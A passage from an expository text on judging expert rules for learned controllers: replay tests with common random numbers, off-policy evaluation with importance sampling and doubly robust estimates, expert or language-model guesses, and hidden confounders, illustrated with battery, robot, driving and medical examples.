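The theorem assumes exact Q-values. If the estimate of D can be too high by up to ε, the new policy may lose up to ε at every step, or ε/(1 − γ) in total, which is 10ε when γ = 0.9. To guard against this, the engineer can follow the rule only where the estimate exceeds the likely error. The theorem also needs a separate D for each state. A positive average over many states is weaker evidence, because a controller that keeps following the rule may end up in states that π rarely visited, where the rule does badly. The test also depends on the reward, so a bad rule can pass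 if the reward is a poor measure of what the engineer wants.

### A battery that sells in hour 3

Suppose a battery can charge in hour 1 or hour 2 and sells its power in hour 3. An expert's rule is to charge in hour 1 if power costs less than 12 cents. The current policy waits in hour 1, then charges in hour 2 if that will make a profit. There are three kinds of day:

| Prices in hours 1, 2 and 3 | Share of days | Profit with the rule | Profit from waiting | Difference |
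|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 30 | 50% | 20 | 16 | +4 |
| 10, 6, 30 | 30% | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| 10, 9, 8 | 20% | −2 | 0 | −2 |

On average, the rule gains

0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 cents a day

If the controller's inputs in hour 1 don't distinguish the three kinds of day, all three begin in the same state. D is then 0.4, and the controller should follow the rule, although doing so loses money on half of all days. If a forecast identifies the kind of day, each kind has its own state and its own D. The controller can then follow the rule only on the first kind of day and gain an average of 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 cents a day, five times as much.

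The most useful result of a test may therefore be a condition to add to the rule. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports a similar result for lessons that language-model agents write for themselves after a task. Some lessons helped in one kind of case and did harm in others, and narrowing their scope fixed some of these and kept their benefits.

Measuring a gain of 0.4 takes many days because the differences vary much more than that from day to day. Their standard deviation is √(13.6 − 0.16) ≈ 3.7, so the average over n days has a standard error of 3.7/√n. The gain equals two standard errors, a common threshold, at about 340 days. Even then, the measured gain would fall below the threshold about half the time. The engineer would need about 680 days for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. In this simple example, the gain of 4 on the first kind of day never varies, so one such day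 is enough to measure it.

### The same chance events or fresh ones

The figure of 340 days assumes that the engineer replays each day twice with the same prices. If they instead tried the rule on one set of days and waiting on another, they would need about 3,700 days in each set. The reason is that for two returns X and Y,

variance of (X − Y) = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y

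On separate days the covariance is zero, and the variance of the difference is 147. On the same day both returns depend on the same selling price, so they rise and fall together, which lowers the variance of the difference to 13.

This technique is called common random numbers. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) applies it to a team of simulated agents that fight a fire. When the program changes one agent's action, it keeps chance events the same in both runs and holds the other agents' actions fixed at that moment. Afterwards, the agents in each run react to what happens in that run, because these later reactions are part of the action's effect.

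A replay of a single day can mislead because it uses knowledge that the controller didn't have. On a day with prices of 10, 6 and 30, the replay shows that the rule cost 4 cents. But if nothing in hour 1 indicated that the price would drop, following the rule was the right decision. The engineer should judge the rule by its average result over many replays. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) prove in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that if the model of the environment is correct, replaying recorded episodes under a new policy gives the same average as simulating new ones.

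Replaying a single episode may also depend on assumptions that no amount of data can check. Suppose two medicines each cure half of all patients. The same patients might respond to both, or each medicine might cure exactly the patients whom the other one fails. If every patient takes only one medicine, the records look the same in both cases. But a patient whom the first medicine failed would have been cured by the second only in the latter case. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) analyse treatment decisions in intensive care in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*. They note that two models can fit unlimited data perfectly and still disagree about individual episodes in this way. Their own experiments use a narrower class of models, in which the data determine the answer. In the medicine example, the average difference between the medicines is zero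 in both cases, so an engineer who needs only the average can avoid the problem.

### Rules that only look useful

A rule can have an excellent record without doing any good. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) simulated a warehouse robot that gets stuck when an obstacle is missing from its map. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, chose how to recover, such as by planning a new route, waiting or calling a human. The program turned the model's repeated choices into rules so that it rarely had to consult the model later. One of the first rules was to wait whenever a pedestrian blocked the route. The robot nearly always got moving again after waiting, so the rule seemed to work, but most of the pedestrians would have walked on whatever the robot did.

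After each episode, the program replays it with one recovery left out. It labels the recovery "needed" if the robot fails in the replay or arrives more than 10 steps later, and "harmful" if the robot arrives more than 10 steps sooner or succeeds where it had failed. If the arrival time hardly changes, it labels the recovery "unnecessary". The program retires a rule once it has ten unnecessary or harmful labels and at most one needed label. In all three runs, it retired the waiting rule in the sixth episode.

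| Rules | Training layouts handled correctly, of 200 | Times the robot waited | New layouts handled correctly, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 197 | 148 | 95 |
| Learned, without feedback | 192 | 517 | 92 |
| Learned, judged by the robot's progress | 194 | 505 | 92.7 |
| Learned, judged by progress and replay | 198 | 351 | 94.7 |

Replay clearly reduced the waiting, but the gain in layouts was small, and one of the three runs with replay did no better on new layouts than the runs without feedback. Even with replay, only 41% of the recoveries were needed, and most of the others just made the robot arrive later.

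Counting labels also ignores the size of each difference in return. Ten short delays are enough to remove a rule that once saved a mission, although the mission may be worth more than all the delays together. Adding up the differences in return would avoid this. The replays also depart from the definition of D after they leave out a recovery, because the program orders no others for 50 steps and then switches to the hand-written rules. If the robot had made a second recovery within those 50 steps, the replay leaves that out too, which can make the first one look more necessary than it was.

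The language model can propose a rule again after the program retires it. When the robot drove the same layout repeatedly, the program retired the rule behind most of the harmful waits in eight of nine runs, but the language model tended to give the same answer when asked again. In two runs, the program had relearned the rule from the model by the next visit, even though the model's prompt included the record of earlier failures.

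An engineer can also test a rule by following it throughout fresh episodes, which measures the effect of adopting the rule rather than the effect of a single decision. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, using six versions of the game *Pac-Man* and five driving simulations. Their program, LEGIBLE, extracts rules from a trained policy and extends them using symmetries that a person supplies. For example, one policy had learned not to go north when there was a wall and no food there, and the program extended this rule to the other three directions. It then ran the policy with and without each set of rules, for 250 episodes in *Pac-Man* and 100 in the driving simulations.

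Depending on the environment, only 5–16% of the rule sets raised the return by a statistically significant amount. Combining a few of the successful ones had a much larger effect. It raised the average return from 785 to 1,195 in one *Pac-Man* level and from 48 to 194 in one motorway simulation. Training the same policies for twice as long raised the returns to only 796 and 74. At a simulated junction, the rules raised the return only from 11.5 to 12.7.

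Tappler and colleagues also tested randomly generated rules. In three of the driving simulations, the random rules passed more often than the rules based on symmetry, for example 24% against 16% when merging into traffic. A rule's origin can therefore be a poor guide to whether it will help a particular policy. The random rules may have corrected weaknesses unrelated to symmetry.

### Finding where a rule is missing

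The same comparison can show where a controller needs a rule it doesn't have. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) examines three learned controllers: Sage, which decides how fast a computer sends data; Pensieve, which chooses streaming video quality; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers. Its program, REGUARD, searches for conditions in which a controller does much worse than the best of several standard methods. Each method runs in its own copy of the network, with the same changes at the same moments. If conditions are so bad that every method fails, the gap is small, so a large gap points to a fault in the controller.

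REGUARD found conditions in which the controllers lost 43–64% of the performance they could have achieved. In one case, Park sent 97% of small jobs to slow servers while fast servers were idle. A simple method that picks the server likely to finish soonest sent 81% of those jobs to the idle fast servers.

The program then compares the controller's actions with those of the better method and writes rules for the states where they differ. In Sage, for example, a rule makes the controller send data slightly faster or slower when certain readings are high or low. When no rule applies, the controller acts as before. The first set of rules closed 79–85% of the gap. After three rounds of searching for new weaknesses and relearning the rules, Sage's worst gap had fallen from 64% to 4%. The rules also slightly improved performance in normal conditions, whereas retraining the controllers on difficult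 conditions could make it much worse.

Comparing two methods' results over a whole episode doesn't show which decision caused the gap. REGUARD marks states as risky because the whole episode went badly, and it bases the direction of the correction on the difference between the two methods' actions. Some of its rules may therefore correct harmless decisions. Tests on other network recordings would expose a bad set of rules, but could miss a single bad rule if the rest work well. To find that rule, an engineer would have to restart the network from the same state and change only the action that the rule corrects.

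### Testing advice before asking for it

If an adviser charges for each answer, the learner has to estimate D before it knows what the advice will be. The program in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* predicts the likely answers and estimates how much each would raise the return. To measure the error in these estimates, it copies simulated states and runs them with and without an answer, using the same chance events. The program asks only if an estimate exceeds the price plus β, an error margin obtained from these runs.

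The experiments used BabyAI, a grid game with written instructions, and small language models as advisers. In a task that required walking to an object, a learner that never queried the adviser scored 0.093. One that queried it at every step made about 3,400 calls over 60 episodes and scored 0.056, because the adviser's poor choices overrode a policy that was improving. The learner that queried selectively made 75 calls and scored 0.122. In a second task, selective querying made no measurable difference.

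The gain seems to have come from asking few questions rather than from choosing the right moments to ask them. A learner that asked the same number of questions early in each episode did about as well. Neither of the error margins worked well. The margin the theory supports was 2.14, more than any answer could be worth, so a learner that used it never asked. The margin used in practice was about 0.002. It was meant to cover 90% of errors, but it covered only 47% in the cases where advice appeared valuable. Calibrating separately for those cases raised this to 85%. One cause was that advice almost never changed the decision in the calibration runs, so these runs contained little evidence about the cases that mattered.

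### Credit for help in language-model training

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use a comparison of this kind to decide how much a language model should learn from attempts in which it had help. The model solves mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In some attempts, a stronger model influences the choice of the next word, mostly where the learner is unsure. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, a guided attempt earns

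credit = α × max(0, its reward − average reward of unguided attempts at the same problem)

If the learner solves a problem by itself a quarter of the time, a correct guided attempt earns a credit of 0.75α and a wrong one earns none. The weight α falls during training. If the learner always solves the problem by itself, guided attempts earn no credit. Training this way raised three models' average scores across nine benchmarks by 3.2 to 4.3 points compared with training without guidance.

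The formula would be too lenient as a test of the adviser, because it counts guided attempts that do worse than average as zero. If the guidance has no effect, a quarter of the guided attempts still succeed and receive 0.75α each, so the average credit is about 0.19α. The average would be zero if the formula kept the negative differences.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests single decisions instead. Its model repairs software in a sandbox, a closed environment that a program can restore to an earlier state. For up to four decisions in each attempt, the program restores the state before the decision, makes the model take a different action, and lets it finish the repair. Each repair scores 1 if the software passes its tests and 0 if not. The credit for the original action is the original score minus the score after the different action. On average, this equals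 the Q-value of the original action minus the average Q-value of the alternatives. The model trained this way solved 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, compared with 36.7% for a model given ordinary training for the same time on the same hardware.

One pair of runs gives only a rough measure of an action's value because the model makes fresh random choices in each run, even though both start from the same state. If two actions each lead to success half the time, their results still differ in half of all pairs. Li and colleagues show that comparing such pairs reduces noise only if the two results are positively correlated strongly enough. The extra runs also raised the compute used for training from 188 to 321 GPU-hours for the same number of original attempts.

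### When the simulator is wrong

More replays reduce the error due to chance, but not the error due to the simulator. Suppose charging the battery an hour early wastes half a cent's worth of power, and the simulator leaves this out. The true average gain from the rule is then 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 cents a day. Every replayed day has the same error, so replaying more days makes the engineer more confident in a rule that loses money.

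Errors that affect both runs equally mostly cancel. If the simulator set the price in hour 3 a cent too high, the comparison would hardly change, because the battery usually sells at that price either way. An engineer with limited time should therefore check the parts of the simulator that the rule's action affects but the usual action doesn't.

A simulator can also have the right physics but generate the wrong mix of situations. Buesing and colleagues tested this in *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, with about 90% of the squares hidden at a time. When a neural network invented the starting layouts, many were impossible to solve, and the estimated returns of three policies were far off. When the network instead reconstructed each layout from a full recorded episode of 50 moves, the estimates were accurate. Replaying real episodes is therefore one way to correct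 the mix of situations. It doesn't correct wrong physics, a problem Buesing and colleagues avoided by giving their program the true rules of movement.

Replays may also drift from the original run because of computer timing. The warehouse robot's steering program had a time limit for each calculation, so the robot could take a different path if the computer was busy. Ceder and colleagues compared each replay with the original recording, frame by frame up to the decision they changed, and ignored the label if the two differed. About 98–99% of the replays passed. They note that limiting the number of calculation steps instead of the time would make the replays exact. Li and colleagues reran each training task three times in advance and kept only the tasks that behaved consistently.

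Many real plants have no simulator that can return to a past state. *Look Back* (2026) learns a model that predicts the alternative outcomes. Without such a model, an engineer has to estimate the difference the rule makes from past records.

### Many rules, and rules that interact

If an engineer tests 100 useless rules at the 5% level, about five will pass by luck. LEGIBLE tested about 90 rule sets on one motorway simulation, and 5% of them passed, which chance alone could explain. The *Pac-Man* results are more convincing, because 8–16% of the rule sets passed, compared with at most 2% of random changes to the policy's actions.

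The study of paid advice used Holm's correction, which makes the test stricter as the number of comparisons grows. The engineer computes each rule's p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if the rule had no effect. With 100 rules, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/100, the next smallest below 0.05/99, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of accepting even one useless rule to at most 5%, but it requires more data. If the battery rule were one of 100 and had to meet the strictest threshold, its gain of 0.4 cents would need about 1,020 replayed days to pass, instead of 340.

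Interactions cause a different problem. Two rules may be useless separately and valuable together, such as one that fetches a key and one that opens the door. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, address this for language-model agents that write lessons from past tasks and read them before later ones. Their method sorts the lessons into eight groups of related ones, because a single lesson rarely has a measurable effect. For every practice task, it includes or leaves out each group at random, like flipping a coin for each. The estimated effect of a group is

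average success with the group − average success without it

Every task provides evidence about all eight groups, so removing one group at a time would take 4.5 times as many tasks as this method for the same precision. If a group adds g only when another group is present, its estimated effect is g/2, because the other group is present half the time. An engineer who tested each group alone would measure zero for both.

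Randomly including or omitting a rule can reveal harm that the agent misses. One agent wrote a rule to always supply an answer when finishing a task, although many tasks don't need one. The program that reviewed the agent's rules marked this one as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. With this and similar rules, the agent supplied an answer on 69% of the tasks that didn't need one, compared with 37.5% without them.

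An average effect can still hide a conflict between rules. Suppose either of two rules alone raises the return by 1, but using both leaves it 1 lower than using neither. Adding the first rule gains 1 if the second is absent and loses 2 if it is present, so its average effect is −0.5. The same is true of the second rule, so an engineer relying on these averages would drop both. Tappler and colleagues avoid this mistake with a program that starts from the rule sets that passed individually, adds them one at a time, and keeps each only if the average return rises. It would keep one of the two conflicting rules and reject the other, but it would miss a pair of rules that help only together, since neither would pass alone.

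Testing every combination of eight groups would take 256 separate comparisons. Pham and colleagues instead choose between a few candidates on fresh practice tasks. These include the selected groups, the complete set of lessons in case they work only together, and no lessons at all. The fresh tasks matter because the best result from a first round of tests is partly luck. With C candidates and n tasks for each, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate's expected success is below the best candidate's by at most

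2 × √(ln(2C/δ)/(2n))

With seven candidates, 1,000 tasks each and δ = 0.05, the bound is 11 percentage points. This is loose, but the method worked well in practice. Average success was 66.9% with the chosen lessons, 55.5% with all the lessons and 54.1% with none.

### A good first step that the policy can't finish

Because D assumes that the current policy takes over after one step, a good rule can fail the test when the policy doesn't know how to continue. In the driving experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a car boxed in by slow traffic had to drop back before it could change lanes and escape. Suppose that dropping back costs 2 and a lane change afterwards gains 10, but the current policy changes lanes only 10% of the time. Then

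D = −2 + 0.1 × 10 = −1

and the rule "drop back when boxed in" fails. If the policy changed lanes 30% of the time, D would be +1 and the same rule would pass.

Something similar happened in language-model training. Jiang and colleagues also tested an existing method that gives the learner the first half of an expert's solution as a hint. The hints raised the average score of the strongest of their three models by 1.3 points but lowered the weakest model's by 1.6. The researchers think the weakest model couldn't finish the partial solutions it was given.

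One remedy is to retest rejected rules as the learner improves. It helps to train the last step of a plan first. For example, the engineer can start the car in the gap behind the slow vehicles and let the learner practise the lane change before testing whether dropping back is worthwhile.

Alternatively, the expert can help finish the episode during the test. Buesing and colleagues trained their *Sokoban* player on simulated episodes in which a mixture of the learner and an expert policy chose the moves, with the expert's share shrinking over time. If an engineer measured D with such a mixture, the car's first step could pass the test before the learner had mastered the second. But the policy improvement theorem would guarantee improvement only over the mixture, so the learner might still do worse if it followed the rule without the expert.

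The engineer can also change several decisions at once and compare the complete sequences, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly. With 20 decisions and four alternatives for each, there are 72,960 ways to change exactly three of them. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that finding the best set of changes to a recorded episode is NP-hard when the states are continuous, so no known method is fast in every case. Their search program always finds the best sequence if similar states lead to similar outcomes, and it was fast on real intensive-care records. If an expert can describe the whole plan, rather than only its first step, the engineer has just one sequence to test and doesn't need the search.

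## Testing a rule from past records

A factory can't rerun last winter with a different rule. Without a simulator, an engineer has to judge the rule from records of what happened when somebody else made the decisions. Estimating the return of one policy from records produced by another is called off-policy evaluation. It often needs a great many records, and it goes wrong if the people who made the decisions knew something that the records leave out.

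### Reweighting past episodes

Suppose operators charged a battery early on 20 days out of 100, picking the days at random. To estimate the profit from charging early every day, an engineer can ignore the other 80 days and count the profit from each early-charging day five times. The weight of 5 is the probability that the new policy charges early (1) divided by the probability that the operators did (0.2).

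If an episode contains several decisions, the engineer multiplies their ratios. Let b be the operators' policy, π the policy under test, and π(a|s) the probability that π takes action a in state s. The importance-sampling estimate is

estimate = average of w × G over all recorded episodes

w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/b(a_T|s_T)

where G is the return of an episode and T its number of steps. For this estimate to be right on average, the operators must sometimes have taken every action that π might take.

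The weights grow quickly with the number of steps. If the operators chose the rule's action half the time at each of ten steps, only one episode in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 follows the rule throughout. Of 10,000 recorded episodes, about ten then have a weight of 1,024 and the rest have a weight of zero. Even if every episode that followed the rule had a return of exactly 100, the estimate would be 72 with seven of them in the records and 133 with thirteen. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records removes this error and adds a small bias, but the estimate still depends on about ten episodes.

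The engineer usually also has to estimate the operators' probabilities, and small errors multiply with each step. If the operators really chose the rule's action 55% of the time and the engineer assumes 50%, each ratio is 10% too large. After ten steps the weight is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times what it should be.

*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) measured the waste in a simulator of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It used a version of the estimate that weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, since later decisions can't affect it. Even so, 1,000 recorded episodes gave only as much information as about 77, on average.

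Comparing returns after a single changed decision, as in the replay test, needs far fewer records. The engineer can take the operators' policy as the baseline and estimate the return if the controller follows the rule once and then acts as the operators would. This needs only one ratio, so about 5,000 of the 10,000 episodes show the rule's action at any given step. But the episodes with and without that action come from different days, so chance events no longer cancel as they do in the replay test. The battery rule needs 3,700 days of each kind, which would take 20 years to record.

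### Correcting a model with real outcomes

Another approach is to fit a model that predicts the reward of each action, and average its predictions for the new policy. This uses every record, but if the model is wrong in some systematic way, more records won't fix it. The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the outcomes that really occurred. For a single decision it is the average of

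R̂(s, π) + [π(a|s)/b(a|s)] × [r − R̂(s, a)]

where r is the recorded reward, R̂(s, a) the reward the model predicts for the recorded action, and R̂(s, π) the reward it predicts if π chooses.

Suppose the model predicts a profit of 18 cents from charging the battery early, the true average is 15.6 cents, and the operators charged early on a random half of days. On those days the real profit averages 2.4 cents below the prediction, and multiplying this difference by the weight of 2 gives an average correction of −4.8 cents. On the other days the weight is zero, so there is no correction. Over all days the correction averages −2.4 cents, so the estimate is 18 − 2.4 = 15.6 cents.

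If the model is right and the probabilities are wrong, r − R̂(s, a) averages to zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The estimate is therefore right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. It also tends to vary less than a plain importance sampling estimate, because the weights multiply only the model's errors, not the whole reward. For longer episodes, a program can apply the same correction at each step, working backwards from the last.

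We can't correct for an action that nobody took. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that has never prescribed a recently developed drug. The hospital's records can't reliably show how well a policy that recommends the drug would perform.

### Filling the gaps with experts' guesses

Tang and Wiens propose asking experts about the missing cases. A clinician would look at a patient's record and guess what would have happened under a treatment the patient didn't receive.

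Simply adding the guesses to the records can distort the estimate even when the guesses are correct. Suppose half of all patients recover whatever the treatment and the other half never do, so the recovery rate is 50% under any policy. The records contain one patient of each kind, both of whom received treatment A. An expert correctly says that the first would also have recovered with treatment B, but gives no guess for the second. If the engineer adds this guess as a third record, two of the three records describe a patient who always recovers, and the estimated recovery rate for a new policy becomes 2/3.

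Tang and Wiens avoid this by splitting each patient's weight between the real outcome and the guesses, so that every patient still counts once. If experts supply a guess g for every untried action and all the actions share the weight equally, the estimate for a single decision is the average of

π(a|s) × r + Σ π(a′|s) × g(a′)

where a is the recorded action and the sum runs over the others. The operators' probabilities have dropped out, and the huge weights with them.

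In a longer episode, the expert has to guess the whole return that would follow if the new policy took over after the untried action. Because this is hard, Tang and Wiens also tested guesses of the return if the usual treatment policy resumed instead, and a way to adjust those guesses with a model built from the records. They repeated the test on 50 sets of 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, with returns between −1 and 1.

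| Guesses | Typical error in estimated return | Correct verdicts on whether the new policy was at least as good as the old |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 76.5% |
| Correct, added as extra records | 0.128 | 50.0% |
| Correct, with shared weights | 0.013 | 95.7% |
| About the usual policy, with shared weights | 0.070 | 86.8% |
| About the usual policy, adjusted with a model | 0.028 | 90.1% |

Without guesses, the method also passed about a third of the policies that were worse than the old one.

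These results are encouraging, but the guesses came from the simulator, not from clinicians, and the formula relies on them heavily. For a fixed rule, it uses each record up to the first step where the operators departed from the rule, then substitutes the expert's guess for everything after that. In the ten-step example, all 10,000 episodes would now count, but about 9,990 of them would depend on a guess.

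Random errors in the guesses did little harm in the simulator, even when they were large, because they average out. An error that all the experts share doesn't. With equal weights and a single decision, the error in the estimate is

(1 − b(a|s)) × the experts' average error

where a is the rule's action. If the experts overrate that action by 2 and the operators took it half the time, the estimate is 1 too high. If the operators took it only 5% of the time, the estimate is 1.9 too high. Clinicians who believe in a rule will probably overrate the results of following it, so the mistaken belief that produced the rule can also help it pass the test.

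Mandyam and colleagues confirmed that imperfect guesses can make an estimate worse than using no guesses. They therefore use the guesses only to fit the reward model in the doubly robust estimate, and compute the correction from real outcomes alone. They prove that this estimate is right on average however biased the guesses are, although bad guesses can make it vary more. For example, if bad guesses raise the model's prediction for charging early from 18 cents to 25, the average correction changes from −2.4 cents to −9.4, and the estimate is still 15.6 cents.

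The proof holds only if the engineer knows how likely the operators were to choose each action, and the operators sometimes took every action the new policy might take. It therefore doesn't cover the untried drug, where the experts' guesses would have been most useful. Without real outcomes to correct the model, any error in the guesses stays in the estimate. The remedy is most useful for actions that appear in the records, but rarely.

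Mandyam and colleagues tried the remedy on real hospital records of patients who received potassium through a drip. They used 652 records of patients without kidney disease to estimate how well the doses given to kidney patients would work. A dose succeeded if the patient's potassium level was within the normal range two hours later. A language model, OpenAI's o1, predicted the level each patient would have reached with another dose. With 100 predictions, the remedy had the smallest error of all the methods, and the shared-weight method of Tang and Wiens had the largest. More predictions reduced the remedy's error at first and then made no difference.

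The comparison is rough, because the researchers took the true success rate from the kidney patients themselves, who may respond differently to the same dose. It also covers only single decisions. Still, language models can supply many guesses cheaply. *APRIL* (Mandyam, 2025) found that such guesses significantly improved estimates in most cases, but only up to a point. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies which guesses to buy when the sources differ in price and quality. A guess helps more when the action is rare in the records but the new policy would take it often.

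### When the operators knew more than the records show

So far the operators have chosen at random or for reasons that the records contain. Now suppose the battery's operators could see a price forecast. On half of all days the price was about to rise, so they charged early and earned 20 cents. On the other days they waited and earned 14.4 cents on average. The records show what they did and what they earned, but not the forecast.

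An engineer who compares the two groups of days would conclude that charging early earns 5.6 cents a day more than waiting. The true difference is 0.4 cents, because charging early would have done badly on the days when the operators waited. The operators earned 17.2 cents a day on average. From the records, the engineer would expect charging early every day to raise this to 20 cents, but it would lower it to 15.6.

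The forecast is an unmeasured confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data. The doubly robust correction doesn't help, because the model and the probabilities both come from the same incomplete records. If the records had included the forecast, the engineer would have seen that nobody charged early on the other days, so there was no evidence of what early charging would do on those days.

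More records of the same kind don't help either. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two environments can produce identical records and still respond differently to the same action, so the engineer can't tell from the records alone which one is real. In one of their examples, both importance sampling and a model-based method estimate an action's value as 0 when its true value is 0.4.

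The statistician Ronald Fisher faced this problem in the 1920s. As Bareinboim and colleagues recount, farmers tended to use pesticide on their best land, which made the pesticide look more effective than it was. Fisher's solution was to choose at random which plots to treat. An engineer can do the same for future records, but not existing ones, by having the controller choose at random between actions that the operators consider acceptable and store the probability of each choice.

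For old records, the engineer can at least use sensitivity analysis to calculate how wrong the estimate might be. Suppose doctors treated half of their patients, and 60% of the treated patients recovered. The engineer assumes that hidden information could at most have doubled or halved the odds of treatment, so any patient's chance of being treated was between 1/3 and 2/3.

In the worst case for the treatment, the doctors gave it to 2/3 of the patients it would cure. Treated patients who recovered make up 30% of all patients, so the treatment would cure 30%/(2/3) = 45% of all patients. In the best case, the doctors gave it to 2/3 of the patients it would fail to cure. Treated patients who didn't recover make up 20% of all patients, so the treatment would fail for 20%/(2/3) = 30% and cure 70%. The records are therefore consistent with any recovery rate from 45% to 70%. If the existing treatment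 cures half of all patients, that range isn't enough to justify a change.

The limit on the odds, here 2, is usually written Γ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods that apply such a limit at every step of a longer episode. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the cautious approach of adopting a policy only if the lower end of the range clears a set threshold. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the range is wide, the engineer should first collect data that reveal the missing factor. But even a narrow range can mislead if Γ is poorly chosen. The records can't show how much the operators knew, so someone who understands their work has to estimate it, and that estimate may be wrong.

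### Learning from someone who decides badly

Hidden information can also make an expert useful after the learner has finished learning, even if the expert's decisions are poor. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, show this with a simulated physician who decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The physician knows the patient's hormone level, mood and wealth. For privacy reasons the learner sees only the hormone level. When that level is low, there are four equally common kinds of patient:

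| Patient | Physician's choice | Chance of good health with the drug | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good mood, wealthy | No drug | 90% | 20% |
| Good mood, poor | Drug | 20% | 90% |
| Bad mood, wealthy | Drug | 30% | 80% |
| Bad mood, poor | No drug | 80% | 30% |

The physician makes the wrong choice every time, and only 25% of the patients are healthy. A learner that sees only the hormone level can't tell the four kinds apart. Whether it always gives the drug or never does, 55% are healthy, and no amount of training can improve on this. But a learner that also sees the physician's choice can do the opposite, and then 85% are healthy.

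The physician's choice is valuable because it depends on mood and wealth, which the learner can't observe. Even a wrong choice is useful if it is wrong in a consistent way. An engineer who scored the physician only on accuracy would lose this information.

The physician's past records would mislead an engineer here too. Among the patients who received the drug, 25% were healthy, the same share as among those who didn't. Importance sampling would therefore estimate that always giving the drug would result in 25% of patients being healthy, when the true figure is 55%.

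The records are still useful if the engineer can combine them with a trial that gives the drug at random. In the trial, 55% of the treated patients are healthy. Half of the patients in the trial are ones to whom the physician would have given the drug anyway, and the records show that 25% of these are healthy with it. The figure for the other half must then be 85%, since

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 85% = 55%

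The engineer can thus calculate the benefit of going against the physician without trying it. This works only when there are two actions. With more, the program has to ask for the physician's choice, record it, and then pick an action at random, so that it learns the result of every combination of physician's choice and action taken.

In a simulation where the learners had to discover all this by trial and error, the learner that saw the physician's choices earned an average reward of about 79. The learner that didn't see them earned 50, barely more than the 49 earned by choosing at random, and the physician earned 19. Starting from 5,000 of the physician's past decisions cut the time to reach a good policy from about 25 episodes to two, because the learner could already learn from the records what happens when it follows the physician.

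Zhang and Bareinboim prove that a learner with the best policy can drop the human's advice without reducing its return if the advice depends only on things the learner can observe. Any method that phases an expert out during training can permanently lower the best return the learner can reach if the expert has information that the learner lacks. Giving the learner the missing measurement would solve the problem, but that may be impossible, as with the patients' private details.

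The example is artificial, since no real physician is wrong about every kind of patient. Doing the opposite of what an expert says would also be fragile in practice, because a policy that had worked well could suddenly do harm if the physician noticed and began to decide differently. But the general result doesn't depend on bad advice. A physician whose choices were somewhat better than chance could add information in the same way.

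Bareinboim and colleagues extend the idea to a person's own inclinations. They imagine a casino whose slot machines sense whether a gambler is drunk and lower the odds on the machine the gambler is inclined to play. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. When inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random, the gamblers win 30% of the time, which is the legal minimum, so the casino passes. Gamblers who always went against their inclination would win 45% of the time. Even a randomised trial can miss the best policy if nobody records what people would have chosen on their own.

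The best policy that takes the intended action into account is provably never worse than the best policy that ignores it, both for single decisions and for sequences. In some environments, a learner that ignores the intended action keeps losing a fixed amount per episode however long it trains, while a learner that uses it can bring its average loss towards zero.

The drawback is that a person has to stay involved. Zhang and Bareinboim calculated the best policy for a learner that may consult the physician only part of the time. Consulting 10% of the time gave about 11% of the possible benefit, 50% gave 46%, and 90% gave 88%. The learner couldn't tell from the hormone level which patients it most needed to ask about, so the benefit fell roughly in proportion to the number of consultations.

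## Estimating an adviser's reliability from agreement and outcomes

Testing every rule by its effect on the return takes a simulator or many records. If the rules come from a few sources, an engineer can instead estimate how often each source is right and weight its advice accordingly. Researchers first studied this problem in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples to sort cases into classes.

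### Revising rules with labelled examples

In the 1980s, machine-learning researchers called a set of expert rules a "domain theory", and they called it an "imperfect domain theory" if it had gaps or mistakes. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik's KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural network) repairs an imperfect theory by turning it into a neural network. Each rule becomes a unit that adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

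Suppose a rule says to turn the heating down if the house is empty and has a gas furnace. Each condition gets a weight of 4, and the threshold is 6. If both conditions hold, the result is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and the output is 0.88. If only one holds, they are −2 and 0.12. The network therefore starts out roughly following the rules. The program then connects each unit weakly to the remaining inputs and trains the network on labelled examples. Training can weaken a condition that doesn't matter or strengthen one the expert left out, such as the condition missing from the ladder rule in *Kangaroo*.

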